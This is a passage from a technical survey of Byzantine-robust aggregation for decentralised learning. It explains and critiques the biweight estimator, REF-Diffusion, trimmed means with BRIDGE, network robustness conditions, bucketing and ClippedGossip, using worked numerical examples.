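Here y is a distance in standard deviations. The usual cutoff, c = 4.685, gives 95% efficiency on normal data. A model's factor is 0.91 at one standard deviation from the centre, 0.67 at two, 0.35 at three and 0.07 at four.

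The biweight has two difficulties. First, an agent has to know the standard deviation of the honest models, and the usual formula for it is as easy to corrupt as the mean. Second, the equation can have several solutions. If a corrupted model lies at 21 and the honest ones lie near 1, an agent that starts at 21 gives every honest model a factor of zero, and its estimate stays at 21.

MM-estimation deals with both by starting from robust but inefficient estimates. Here, the starting point is the median, and the scale comes from the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median of the values' distances from their median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation on normal data. The biweight then refines the starting point. In theory, the refined estimate keeps the median's tolerance of nearly 50% outliers and gains the biweight's efficiency.

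Other estimators reach a similar efficiency. The Hodges–Lehmann estimator, the median of all pairwise averages, has an efficiency of 3/π, about 0.955, and needs no estimate of scale, but Park and colleagues put its breakdown point at only 29%. *Variance Reduced Median-of-Means Estimator for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Inference* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) corrects the median with counts taken at many quantile levels. The quantiles of a normal distribution are symmetric about its centre, so the 25% and 75% points together carry information that the median leaves out. The efficiency of the corrected estimator again approaches 3/π, and five levels are enough to exceed 0.9, according to *Byzantine-robust distributed one-step estimation* (2023).

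*On Robust Aggregation for Distributed Data* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Huber penalty, which gives 95% efficiency with a cutoff of 1.345 standard deviations. The method first transforms the estimates so that their coordinates become independent, which a coordinate-by-coordinate median doesn't do. Like the method of Tu and colleagues, it relies on a central server and an estimate of the noise. Tu and colleagues take that estimate from a machine they assume to be honest. Li and colleagues combine estimates from all machines with a geometric median, because nobody knows in advance which machines to trust. Their efficiency result holds only if the number of corrupted machines grows more slowly than √K.

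### A neighbourhood of five

Suppose an agent's neighbourhood holds the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4 and 21, and only the last is corrupted. The mean of the four honest values is 1.05. The mean of all five is 5.04, but their median is 1.1.

The distances from the median are 0.3, 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 19.9, so the MAD is 0.3 and the estimated standard deviation is 0.3 × 1.4826 = 0.445. Models more than 4.685 × 0.445 = 2.08 away get no weight.

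| Value | Factor in the first pass | Factor in the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.959 | 0.971 |
| 0.9 | 0.982 | 0.990 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 1.4 | 0.959 | 0.944 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Resulting estimate | 1.0497 | 1.0472 |

Further passes settle at 1.0471. The estimate is 0.003 from the honest mean, while the median is 0.05 from it.

Part of the median's error here comes from the corrupted value. The median of the four honest values is 1.0, and the corrupted value of 21 raises it to 1.1 by adding one more value on the high side. The same happens in the 32-agent network. If the honest messages are normally distributed and one corrupted message is always far above them, the median is about 0.04 standard deviations too high in every round.

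That push is small but always in the same direction, so it accumulates as the pushes on an average do. The honest messages differ by μ times the gradient noise, and each round's gradient step removes a fraction μ of the existing error. The two factors of μ cancel, so the error settles at about 0.04 standard deviations of the gradient noise, whatever the step size. With μ = 0.01, the remaining random error is about 0.015 standard deviations, so the bias is more than twice as large. The biweight has no such bias, because a message beyond the cutoff doesn't affect the result. This is a stronger argument for it than efficiency alone, at least when the corrupted messages are extreme.

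The biweight can be less accurate than the median when errors are less extreme. If a faulty agent sends 2.5 instead of 21, the median is still 1.1, but the biweight gives 2.5 a factor of about 0.35 and settles at 1.17, further from the honest mean. The biweight gains its efficiency by giving weight to models at moderate distances, and some of those may be wrong.

### REF-Diffusion and its theorem

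REF-Diffusion keeps the gradient step of ordinary diffusion and changes only the combination. Once agent k has its neighbours' models, it

1. computes the median and the MAD of each coordinate over its neighbourhood, and uses them to start the biweight iteration
2. takes the weighted average with the factors that the iteration produces.

A neighbour can have nearly full weight in one coordinate and none in another. Agents don't need to classify any neighbour as corrupted or store a record of its past behaviour.

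The convergence theorem requires that fewer than half of the models in every honest agent's neighbourhood come from corrupted agents, and that the estimator's breakdown point be above the actual share of corrupted models. The honest agents must form a connected network among themselves. Each agent's loss must be strongly convex, with a gradient that changes at a limited rate. The noise in each agent's gradient estimates must average to zero, and its variance must grow no faster than the squared distance from the optimum.

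Under these conditions and one approximation, Vlaski and colleagues prove that every honest agent's model ends up near the same point, which minimises a weighted average of the honest agents' expected losses. The expected squared distance from that point is proportional to the step size μ.

The weights in that average depend on where the corrupted agents are. Once an agent ignores its corrupted neighbours, it scales up its other weights so that they again add up to one. If the original weights are symmetric, as Metropolis weights are, an agent's influence on the final model is proportional to the weight it originally gave to honest agents, itself included. An agent that gave half its weight to corrupted neighbours therefore has half the influence of one with no corrupted neighbours. This unequal influence doesn't change the target if all agents' losses have the same minimum, but it does if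 their data differ.

The approximation is that the factor b is close to 1 for every honest neighbour and close to 0 for every corrupted one. Under this approximation, REF-Diffusion becomes ordinary diffusion among the honest agents, and the theorem follows from known results. But the proof then assumes that honest and corrupted models have been separated, which is the hard part of the problem. The breakdown point doesn't justify this assumption, because it guarantees only that the estimate stays within some finite distance, not that corrupted models get no weight.

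The approximation is fairly rough even for honest models. A model two standard deviations from the centre has a factor of 0.67, and about one normal value in twenty lies at least that far out. The effects on both sides cancel when the noise is symmetric, apart from the 5% loss of efficiency, but not when it is skewed. In the example of Karimireddy and colleagues, where the mean is 1.5 and the median is 1.26, the biweight with the usual cutoff gives about 1.29 when there are very many agents. It removes hardly any of the median's error because it too discards the long tail that pulls the mean up. Small coordinated biases can also still distort the results of rules of this kind.

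### How demanding the simulation was

REF-Diffusion was the Tukey-based estimator in the 32-agent simulation. Vlaski and colleagues conclude that it performs about as well as averaging when no agent deviates and stays accurate when some do. The results support the claim of robustness in this setting, but the setting is favourable in several ways.

With a step size of 0.01, even the smallest offset, 10, puts the corrupted message about 10,000 standard deviations away from the honest ones, so any reasonable cutoff excludes it. The runs included no errors of moderate size, such as the 2.5 in the example above, for which the biweight can do worse than the median.

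The simulation is also a poor measure of the efficiency gain. Each agent computes its gradient from one observation, so near the solution the noise in each coordinate is the product of two normal variables, the input and the observation error. Such products cluster around zero and have heavy tails. The median of 32 of them is more precise than their mean, so the 36% loss that motivates the method does not arise in the simulation. It would arise if agents averaged many observations per step, which brings the noise closer to normal.

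A comparison with the geometric median would have been useful too. Vlaski and colleagues describe it as robust but inefficient, which is true for single numbers. The geometric median weights each model by one over its distance from the centre. When models have many coordinates with equal normal noise in each, all honest models lie at nearly the same distance, so this is nearly the same as averaging them equally. Its efficiency is 0.79 with two coordinates and 0.95 with ten, as in the simulation. On such noise it would match the biweight's efficiency, but it never gives a distant model zero weight, as the biweight does.

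Most importantly, every agent in the simulation was linked to all the others, and all drew data from the same distribution. Each agent could therefore estimate the centre and the scale from 32 messages that differed only because of gradient noise. In a sparse network, an agent receives far fewer messages, and its neighbours' models also differ because they have averaged with different agents.

Small samples affect the scale estimate most. According to Park and colleagues, even after multiplication by 1.4826, the MAD is too low by an average of 33% with three values, 26% with four and 18% with five. *Robust estimation in very small samples* (2002) finds that a robust estimate of the centre needs at least three values and a robust estimate of scale at least four. Each agent in the ring of four has a neighbourhood of three, which is too small for a robust estimate of scale.

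With three values, the MAD is the distance from the middle value to the nearer of the other two. Suppose three honest agents send 1.00, 1.01 and 1.30. The median is 1.01 and the MAD is 0.01, so the cutoff is only 0.07 and the receiving agent discards 1.30. In general, the farther value gets no weight when its distance from the median is more than about seven times that of the nearer value. With three honest, normally distributed values, this happens 22% of the time, or about 15% if the MAD is corrected for its average bias. An agent that uses the method in such a small neighbourhood will regularly discard one of its three honest values, even when no agent in the network is corrupted.

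## Trimmed averages on sparse networks, and the extra links they need

To use the biweight, an agent has to estimate how widely the honest models are spread, and three or four neighbours are too few for that. A trimmed mean needs no such estimate, only a limit on how many neighbours may be corrupted. Fang, Yang and Bajwa (2019) built a decentralised training method, *BRIDGE*, on this rule and proved that it converges despite Byzantine agents, provided the network has enough links.

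Let b be the largest number of corrupted agents that the method should withstand. In each round, every agent sends its model to its neighbours. For each parameter separately, it drops the b largest and b smallest values it received and averages the rest with its own value, which it never drops. It then takes a gradient step:

new w = (trimmed average) − μ · (gradient of the agent's loss at its old w)

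In the following round, b is 1, the step size μ is 0.1, and the agent has four neighbours, of which S is corrupted.

| | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Own model | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Neighbour P | 0.8 (dropped) | 2.3 |
| Neighbour Q | 1.2 | 1.9 (dropped) |
| Neighbour R | 1.1 | 2.6 (dropped) |
| Neighbour S | 9.0 (dropped) | 2.4 |
| Average of the rest | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Gradient at the old model | 0.5 | −1.0 |
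| New model | 1.05 | 2.4 |

A plain average of the first parameter would have been 2.62. In the second parameter, trimming keeps S's value, but that value lies between the honest agents' values 1.9 and 2.6 and equals 0.29 · 1.9 + 0.71 · 2.6. The result is therefore a weighted average of honest values alone, with weights of 0.33 for the agent itself, 0.33 for P, 0.10 for Q and 0.24 for R.

The convergence proof depends on rewriting each surviving corrupted value as a weighted average of honest values, which is always possible. If a corrupted value survives trimming, there are at most b − 1 others, so the b values dropped at each end include at least one honest value. The surviving value lies between an honest value from each end and is therefore a weighted average of the two.

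### How many neighbours an agent needs

Trimmed averaging is older than decentralised learning. In *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986), Dolev, Lynch and colleagues wanted computers that start with different numbers, such as clock readings, to end up with nearly equal ones. The honest computers' final values had to be as close together as desired and lie within the range of their starting values. In their algorithm, each computer drops the b largest and b smallest values and averages a selection of the others. With at least 3b + 1 computers, all linked to one another, the range of honest values at least halves in each round.

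Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, asked which other networks allow this. They proved that every agent needs at least 2b + 1 neighbours, not counting itself. This minimum applies to any rule that computes the next value from the current ones and always keeps it within the honest range.

Two neighbours are too few when b is 1. Suppose an agent holds 0 and receives −5 from one neighbour and 10 from the other. If the first neighbour is corrupted, the honest values are 0 and 10, so the agent must not go below 0. If the second is corrupted, the honest values are −5 and 0, so it must not go above 0. The agent cannot tell which neighbour is corrupted, so it has to stay at 0. The corrupted neighbour can repeat this in every round and keep the agent from ever moving towards the others.

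To withstand one corrupted agent, an agent therefore needs three neighbours and the network needs at least four agents. To withstand two, an agent needs five neighbours and the network at least seven agents. The ring of four agents does not meet the neighbour requirement, because each agent has only two. With so few neighbours, trimming can be harmful even if every agent is honest. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) points out that an agent may discard every value it receives, in every round.

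### Why connectivity is not enough

Having 2b + 1 neighbours is necessary but not sufficient. For example, six agents can form two groups of three, with each agent linked to the other two in its group and to one partner in the other group. Every agent then has three neighbours, and disconnecting the network requires removing at least three agents. But if the first group starts at 0 and the second at 10, each agent in the first group receives 0, 0 and 10. With b = 1, it drops the 10 and one 0, averages the remaining 0 with its own, and stays at 0. The second group stays at 10 in the same way, so the groups never agree, even though no agent is corrupted.

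The same happens in larger networks of this kind. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, describe two groups of equal size, in which each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one partner in the other. As the groups grow, disconnecting the network requires removing more agents, but trimming still blocks all exchange between the two groups.

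Connectivity counts the separate paths through a network, which some older algorithms can use to let agents agree. These algorithms work if the network stays connected after the loss of any 2b agents, as long as a corrupted agent must send all its neighbours the same message. But the agents usually have to know the layout of the whole network. With trimming, an agent knows only its own neighbours, so some single agent must receive enough outside information directly.

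LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues formally defined this requirement in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (2013). A group of agents is r-reachable if at least one member has r or more neighbours outside the group. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups with no member in common, at least one is r-reachable. In the six-agent example, no agent has more than one neighbour outside its own group of three, so the network is only 1-robust.

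LeBlanc and colleagues prove that trimming leads to agreement if the network is (2b + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than b corrupted neighbours. In the main step, they compare the honest agents with the highest values to those with the lowest. At least one agent in one of these groups has 2b + 1 neighbours outside its group. At most b of them are corrupted and the agent discards at most b values on that side, so at least one honest outside value stays in its average and pulls it towards the others. This repeats until the gap between the groups closes.

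The requirement is tight in one sense, since agreement fails in some 2b-robust networks. The exact condition for Byzantine agents is that the network left after removing all corrupted agents be (b + 1)-robust. A designer can't know in advance which agents will be corrupted, and so has to plan for every possibility.

Their version of the rule discards fewer values than BRIDGE does. An agent drops up to b values larger than its own and up to b smaller, so if its own value is the largest, it drops nothing at the top. Both versions stop an attacker from moving the agreed value outside the range of honest values, but not from choosing a value inside it. In LeBlanc and colleagues' simulation with 14 agents, the honest agents started between 0 and 1, and a single corrupted agent could still bring them to any value in that range by sending that value constantly.

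### The number of links

LeBlanc and colleagues also show how to build a suitable network by starting with a small r-robust one and adding agents one at a time, each linked to at least r existing agents. Five fully linked agents form a 3-robust network, which is enough for b = 1. They have ten links, and each further agent adds three, so a network of 50 agents has 145 links. For b = 2, the network starts with nine fully linked agents, which have 36 links, and each further agent adds five, giving 241 links for 50 agents. If all 50 agents are honest and use plain averaging, they need only 49 links to be connected.

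These totals may not be the smallest possible. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) look for networks with the fewest links, but only among those with the highest robustness possible for their number of agents.

Checking an existing network is harder than building a new one. A direct check has to consider every pair of separate groups of agents, and 50 agents form about 3.6 × 10²³ such pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete, so no fast method works for all networks unless fast methods also exist for a large class of other hard problems.

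Their results for random networks are more encouraging. If every possible link exists with the same probability, a large network becomes r-robust at about the same density at which every agent has r neighbours. This happens when the average number of links per agent reaches about

ln K + (r − 1) · ln(ln K)

for K agents. For 1,000 agents, the formula gives about 7 links per agent for a network that is merely connected, 11 for one that withstands one corrupted neighbour per agent, and 15 for two. The two separate groups in the earlier example are thus an unusual layout for a random network, though not for one that people have designed around offices, cities or sensor clusters. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* describes the stronger condition as the price of an algorithm that agents can afford to run.

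### From agreement to learning

Agreement alone is not enough to train a model, because agents could train separately and then agree on a value between their results without accounting for how much data each agent used. Suppose one agent's loss is w² and another's is 9(w − 10)², because the second has nine times as much data. The midpoint between their optima is 5, but the sum of their losses is lowest at 9.

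Su and Vaidya, and separately Sundaram and Gharesifard, therefore combined trimmed consensus with gradient steps for models that consist of a single number. Sundaram and Gharesifard proved that the honest agents end up between the smallest and largest of their own optima. From any value outside that range, every honest agent's gradient step points back towards it.

*ByRDiE* (Yang and Bajwa, 2017) extended the approach to models with many parameters by updating one parameter at a time, so that each update still involves a single number. But each update depends on the ones before it, so the agents can't update the parameters in parallel. One pass over a model with d parameters needs d rounds of messages and d gradient computations, which is impractical for large models, according to *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019). BRIDGE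 updates all parameters at once and needs one gradient computation per round.

The theorem for BRIDGE requires a network condition close to that of LeBlanc and colleagues. After all corrupted agents are removed and each honest agent then loses any b of its remaining incoming links, the network must still contain a group of at least b + 1 agents from which information can reach all the others, whichever links are lost. A (2b + 1)-robust network with at most b corrupted agents always meets this condition. Fang and colleagues say that no efficient test for the condition is known, but they found that random networks usually meet it when every agent has more than 2b neighbours. This finding fits the result of Zhang and colleagues.

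The gradients must also be bounded and change at a limited rate, and the step size must shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. Under these conditions, the differences between honest models shrink at the same rate. If, in addition, the training losses are bounded and strongly convex and all agents draw their data from the same distribution, every honest model approaches the one that minimises the expected loss. The remaining error is of the order of

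√(‖α‖²/n)

where n is the number of data points per agent, and constants, logarithms and the number of parameters are left out. The list α contains the weights that the honest agents' gradients have in the shared model, and ‖α‖² is the sum of their squares. If K honest agents count equally, this sum is 1/K, which gives the rate for pooled data, 1/√(nK). If only one agent counts, the sum is 1 and the error is 1/√n, the same as for an agent that trains alone.

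Fang and colleagues place BRIDGE between these two cases, but they give no formula for α, which depends on the network, the data and the attack, so the theorem cannot be used to calculate how much an agent gains by cooperating. He and colleagues raise a similar objection, that neither Su and Vaidya nor Sundaram and Gharesifard give evidence that their methods beat training alone. The bound does not give a useful estimate of training time either, because its constants depend on the number of ways to remove b links from every agent. With 50 agents, about 24 neighbours each and b = 2, that number exceeds 10¹⁰⁰.

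A second theorem covers non-convex losses, if training starts close enough to a solution. It assumes that wherever the gradient of the expected loss is zero, the loss curves upwards in every direction. This rules out saddle points, which are common in neural network losses, so the theorem gives little assurance for the neural network that Fang and colleagues tested.

### When the agents' data differ

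The proof relies heavily on the assumption that all agents draw from the same distribution. All honest agents then have the same expected gradient, so any weighted average of their gradients points in the right direction. If their distributions differ, the result depends on the weights, which trimming changes from round to round.

Suppose five honest agents are all linked to one another, and each has a single number as its model. Four have measured 10 and the fifth has measured 20, and each agent's loss is half the squared distance between its model and its measurement. The average loss is lowest at 12. With b = 1, the fifth agent's gradient steps always keep its model above the others, so the other four drop it in every round. They settle at 10, and the fifth agent's model also approaches 10 as the step size shrinks, so its data have no effect on the result.

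If the fifth agent had measured 1,000, the others would still settle at 10. Trimming is meant to give this protection, but it discards true measurements that are rare as well as false ones.

When a model has many parameters, each can have its own set of weights, so the combined step need not be a gradient step for any weighted average of the honest losses. The guarantee that the result lies between the agents' own optima applies only when the model is a single number.

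### Experiments with BRIDGE

Fang and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 50 agents, each holding 1,200 images. Each pair of agents had a link with probability 0.5, and two or four agents were Byzantine and sent random numbers. The experiments also covered versions of BRIDGE that replace the trimmed mean with one of three other combination rules. These rules differ in the number of neighbours they require and the computation they need per round for m neighbours and d parameters.

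| Combination rule | Neighbours needed for b = 1 | Neighbours needed for b = 2 | Work per round grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 3 | 5 | m · d |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 | 1 | m · d |
| Krum | 4 | 5 | m² · d |
| Repeated Krum, then trimmed mean | 6 | 9 | m² · d |

The number of neighbours given for the median is only what an agent needs to compute it. Vaidya and colleagues' argument implies that an agent with one neighbour has no protection if that neighbour is corrupted.

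Without an attack, a linear classifier reached 88% accuracy with plain averaging, the trimmed mean, the median and Krum, and 84% with Krum and trimming combined. A convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, reached 92% to 95% with all the rules. Under attack, plain averaging failed with both kinds of model, and did worse with four Byzantine agents than with two. Fang and colleagues plot the accuracies under attack and describe the models trained with the four robust rules as relatively good. ByRDiE also withstood two Byzantine agents, but needed thousands of times as much communication to reach its final result.

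They then gave each agent images of only one digit. The trimmed mean was as accurate as with shuffled data when zero or two agents were Byzantine, but lost about 9 percentage points of accuracy with four. Only five agents held each digit, so four Byzantine agents could in the worst case remove 80% of one digit's images. A method by Peng and Ling that penalises disagreement between neighbours instead of trimming lost about as much, which suggests that trimming alone did not cause the loss. When each agent had images of two digits, neither method lost accuracy.

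However, random numbers are an easy attack to filter out, and an average of 24 neighbours per agent is a lot. None of these runs included agents that train alone, so it is unclear how much of the 88% an agent could have reached with its own 1,200 images.

*Resilient Peer-to-peer Learning based on Adaptive Aggregation* (Bhowmick and Koutsoukos, 2025) used harder attacks and unevenly distributed data. In one task, 30 agents, 13 of them corrupted, learned to recognise people's activities from sensor readings. Under an attack that makes small, consistent changes to the models, agents using the trimmed mean, the median or Krum failed to learn. Only the paper's own rule worked, in which an agent tests its neighbours' models on its own data and gives more weight to those with a low loss. But more than a third of the agents were corrupted, so the trimmed mean had no guarantee in this test. On MNIST,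 with 3 of 10 agents corrupted, the median did about as well as the paper's rule.

### What an agent gives up

An agent with m neighbours discards 2b of the m values it receives for each parameter, even if no neighbour is corrupted. With 24 neighbours and b = 2, it discards one value in six, which helps to explain why trimming did not reduce accuracy in the tests without an attack. With the minimum of 2b + 1 neighbours, it keeps only one received value and averages it with its own. For b = 1 and equal normal noise, the agent has four models, but the result is only about as precise as the mean of 2.8.

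More links reduce this loss, but each one requires an agent to receive another full copy of the model in every round. In a sensor network, some links may be physically impossible. He and colleagues criticise trimming mainly because it works only if the honest agents are densely linked and each has an honest majority among its neighbours.

The agents also have to choose b before they know how many of them are corrupted. If Q in the first example were also corrupted and sent 9.0 for the first parameter, the agent would drop only one of the two false values and its average would be 3.7 instead of 1.1. Raising b to 2 would prevent this, but the agent has only four neighbours, so it would discard everything it receives and train alone.

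## Two groups joined by one link: when robust rules discard honest information

Trimming can cut honest agents off from each other even when there are no false values to remove. The earlier example, in which two groups of three stayed at 0 and 10, was artificial, but He and colleagues found the same failure when they trained image classifiers. They used a "dumbbell" network, in which two groups of ten honest agents are joined by one link and every agent is linked to all the others in its group. They compare this layout to continents that are well connected internally but depend on an undersea cable to reach each other.

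### Half the digits

In the main experiment, the agents trained on MNIST for 900 rounds and none was corrupted. One group held the digits 0 to 4 and the other 5 to 9. With the geometric median, the trimmed mean or a filter named MOZI, the average of the first group's models reached only about 50% accuracy, as one would expect from a model that can recognise only five of the ten digits. All three rules did well when both groups had the same mix of digits.

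The information is lost at the two agents that share the connecting link. Each has eleven models in its neighbourhood, ten from its own group (including its own model) and one from the other. Suppose a parameter is close to 0 in the first group and close to 10 in the second. In the first group, the trimmed mean drops the value near 10 because it is the largest. The geometric median stays close to 0 because ten models outweigh one, however far away that one is. MOZI keeps the neighbours' models closest to the agent's own, then rejects any with a higher loss than the agent's model on a sample of the agent's data. A model trained on classes 5 to 9 fails both checks in a group that has only classes 0 to 4.

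The trimmed mean discards the outside message only if the agents prepare for at least one corrupted neighbour. They have to, because they don't know that everyone is honest.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found a similar loss with a central server that receives every message. Their 20 honest agents trained on a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others. When the data were shuffled across agents, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median reached about 98% accuracy. When the agents held different digits, the three rules reached 90%, 80% and 83% respectively, while plain averaging stayed at 99%. Larger batches would not have helped, because they reduce the noise in each agent's gradient but not the differences between agents' data.

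An attacker can exploit these differences without sending anything false. In another test by Karimireddy and colleagues, 5 of 25 agents copied the messages of one honest agent, which made its data seem more common than they were. With different digits at each agent, averaging still reached 93% accuracy, but the geometric median fell to 79%, the coordinate-wise median to 64% and Krum to 37%. No filter can pick out the copies by their content, because they are identical to an honest agent's messages.

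### Two groups with the same data

He and colleagues also trained a larger neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, again on the dumbbell and without corrupted agents. This time both groups drew their data from the same distribution. With the geometric median or the trimmed mean, averaging the ten models in either group gave a model that was more than 80% accurate, but averaging all 20 gave one that was less than 30% accurate.

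The two groups had reached different solutions. Neural networks can make similar predictions with very different parameters, for example because the same internal units appear in a different order, and averaging the parameters of two good networks may produce a useless one. The problem would hardly affect an agent that only uses its own group's model. But the agents no longer train one shared model, and neither group benefits from the other's data.

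### Bucketing and one more link

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing to make messages more alike before a robust rule compares them. The receiver shuffles the messages, groups them into buckets of s, averages each bucket and applies the rule to the averages. This divides the variance between honest messages by s. It can also multiply the corrupted share by s, because one false message can corrupt a bucket's average. If 3 of 10 messages are false, buckets of two can leave 3 of 5 averages corrupted, and a median then fails.

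*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that random buckets may group similar messages together in some rounds, leaving the differences as large as before, and that an attacker can save its most harmful messages for those rounds.

On the dumbbell, He and colleagues used buckets of two. The trimmed mean rose above 50% but still did worse than their own rule, ClippedGossip. The geometric median gained only one percentage point, and MOZI hardly changed. A likely reason is that the eleven models form six buckets, and the outside model still affects only one of them. In the example with 0 and 10, the outside model's bucket usually averages 5, which is closer to the others but still an outlier.

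Adding one random link between the groups raised the spectral gap γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286. With plain averaging, disagreement then falls to 1% in about 160 rounds instead of about 300. Plain averaging and ClippedGossip learned faster with the extra link, as the theory predicts, but the other three rules remained at 50%. An agent at the end of either link usually still has ten models from its own group and one from outside. With both the extra link and bucketing, all the rules exceeded 50%.

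### How ClippedGossip works

ClippedGossip keeps every neighbour's model but limits how far each can pull an agent from its own. One round of training has four steps:

1. The agent updates a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum, and takes a step against it. This reduces the noise in which an attacker could hide small false changes.
2. It sends the resulting model φₖ to its neighbours and receives theirs.
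3. It measures how far each neighbour's model is from its own. If the distance is greater than a limit τ, the clipping radius, it moves that model straight towards its own until the distance is τ.
4. It takes the usual weighted average.

The last two steps amount to

new wₖ = φₖ + sum of aₖₗ · clip(φₗ − φₖ) over all neighbours l

where clip(z) = z · min(1, τ/‖z‖). Suppose an agent's own model is (1.0, 2.0), the radius is 1, and it gives itself and each of its three neighbours a weight of 1/4.

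| Neighbour | Model | Difference from own model | Distance | Difference after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1.3, 2.4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Q | (0.2, 2.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| R | (7.0, 10.0) | (6.0, 8.0) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped differences add up to (0.1, 1.8). A quarter of this is (0.025, 0.45), so the new model is (1.025, 2.45). A plain average would have given (2.375, 4.25).

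R moves the agent by 1/4 · 1 = 0.25, and a more extreme message would not have moved the agent further. This limits the damage if R is corrupted, but still lets some information through in every round if R is the only link to another honest group. A trimmed mean would have dropped that information.

In the MNIST experiment with different digits in each group, ClippedGossip learned about as fast as plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, also with different data in each group, the average of all 20 models was better than the average of either group's ten when they were trained with ClippedGossip, but worse when they were trained with the geometric median or the trimmed mean.

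### What the theorems guarantee

Let δ be the largest total weight that any honest agent gives to its corrupted neighbours, and let V be the mean squared distance of the honest models from their mean. He and colleagues prove that, after one round with a suitable clipping radius, the mean squared distance of the honest models from that old mean is at most

(1 − γ + c·√δ)² · V

where c is a constant. The factor 1 − γ comes from averaging, and c·√δ allows for both the corrupted messages and the clipping of honest ones. If δ is zero, the bound is the same as for plain averaging. With corrupted agents, the mean of the honest models can also move, by a squared distance of up to c²·δ·V.

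The bound guarantees progress only if c·√δ is smaller than γ. The proof uses c = √32, so δ must be below γ²/32. This limit is about 3% even when all honest agents are linked to one another and γ is 1. On the original dumbbell, the limit is 0.0007%, but a single corrupted neighbour at the end of the connecting link would have a weight of about 8%.

He and colleagues write that a gap of 0.35 and a corrupted share of 10% are enough for provable robustness. Their constants don't support this, because γ²/32 is only 0.4% at that gap. They note that a more careful proof would improve the constants, and Gaucher and colleagues later proved robustness under a much milder condition.

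A second theorem covers training with gradient steps, including on non-convex losses. It requires δ to be at most a small constant times γ². The squared gradient of the average honest loss, averaged over the rounds, then falls to a level of the order of

δ·ζ²/γ²

where ζ² is the mean squared difference between an honest agent's gradient and the honest average. More training does not lower this error floor. It doubles if δ doubles and quadruples if the gap halves, while the extra link on the dumbbell would reduce it by a factor of about 3.4 for the same δ. The floor is zero if there are no corrupted agents or if all honest agents have the same expected gradient.

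The proof allows δ up to γ²/10,240 and gives a floor of 32,000·δζ²/γ², which is about 3ζ² at the largest allowed δ. When an agent trains alone until its own gradient is zero, the squared gradient of the average loss is typically about ζ². The theorem therefore guarantees an improvement over training alone only when δ is less than about a third of its limit.

The ratio δ/γ² seems to describe the difficulty well, whatever the constants. In a simulation without gradient steps, two of four honest agents started at 0 and two at 200, and corrupted neighbours tried to keep the two pairs apart. The final error of ClippedGossip grew almost linearly with δ/γ², and neither δ nor the gap alone explained it.

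### A network on which no rule works

He and colleagues prove that some dependence on the gap is unavoidable. Their proof uses two honest groups, A and B, joined by one link, and a single corrupted agent with one link to each group. Every honest agent starts with the value 0 or 1, and the goal is to find the average of these values.

The corrupted agent pretends to be the entrance to a third group of the same size. It calculates what every agent in that group would do and sends the messages that would come out of it. There are two possible situations:

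| | Values in A | Values in B | Values in the invented group | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| World 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

In both worlds, group A appears to have links to two other groups, one with zeros and one with ones. A receives the same messages whichever group is real, so any rule must give its agents the same answer in both worlds. The correct answers are 0 and 0.5, so in at least one world A is wrong by 0.25 or more. More rounds or a more complicated rule would not help.

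With 1,000 agents in each group, the attacker has only two of about a million links. But each group depends on so few outside links that it is like a single agent with two neighbours, one of them corrupted. Larger groups make the problem worse because, with n agents in each group, the corrupted neighbour's weight shrinks roughly as 1/n, while the spectral gap shrinks roughly as 1/n².

The proof doesn't rule out learning within each group. He and colleagues expect that agents in a well-connected group would still agree with each other, but leave the proof to future work. The argument assumes that agents cannot check identities. If everyone had a list of all members and could verify digital signatures, the attacker could not invent a thousand agents. Without such a list, the practical remedy is to add links between the groups, which He and colleagues recommend doing at random.

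### The clipping radius

The theorems use a radius that an agent cannot calculate. It comes from a balance between two errors. Let D be the sum, over an agent's honest neighbours, of each one's weight times its squared distance from the agent's own model. Clipping an honest model at distance d moves it by d − τ, which is never more than d²/τ, so clipping honest models changes the average by at most D/τ. Corrupted neighbours with a total weight of δₖ can pull the agent by at most δₖ·τ. The two limits are equal when

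τ = √(D/δₖ)

An agent can calculate D and δₖ only if it knows which neighbours are honest, in which case it could ignore the others. The formula also uses expected squared distances, but an agent observes only one set of models per round. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) object in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* that this breaks the basic assumption of the problem.

He and colleagues used the theoretical radius in the simulation with four honest agents. For image classification, they used a fixed radius of 1 in most MNIST runs and 0.1 in another. They also proposed an adaptive rule, in which the agent leaves out the most distant models, up to a total weight of δ, and sets the radius to the square root of the weighted sum of the squared distances to the rest. In the example with P, Q and R, if δ is 1/4, the agent leaves out R and gets a radius of √(0.25/4 + 1/4) = 0.56. If R is the only corrupted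 neighbour, the theoretical radius is twice as large, 1.12. If all three are honest, the theoretical radius is infinite and the agent should average as usual.

No theorem covers the fixed or adaptive radius. In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher and colleagues note that a fixed radius cannot satisfy their robustness condition. Suppose the honest models are within 0.01 of one another and the radius is 1. A corrupted neighbour with a weight of 1/4 can still move an agent by 0.25 in one round, far more than the disagreement that averaging is meant to remove.

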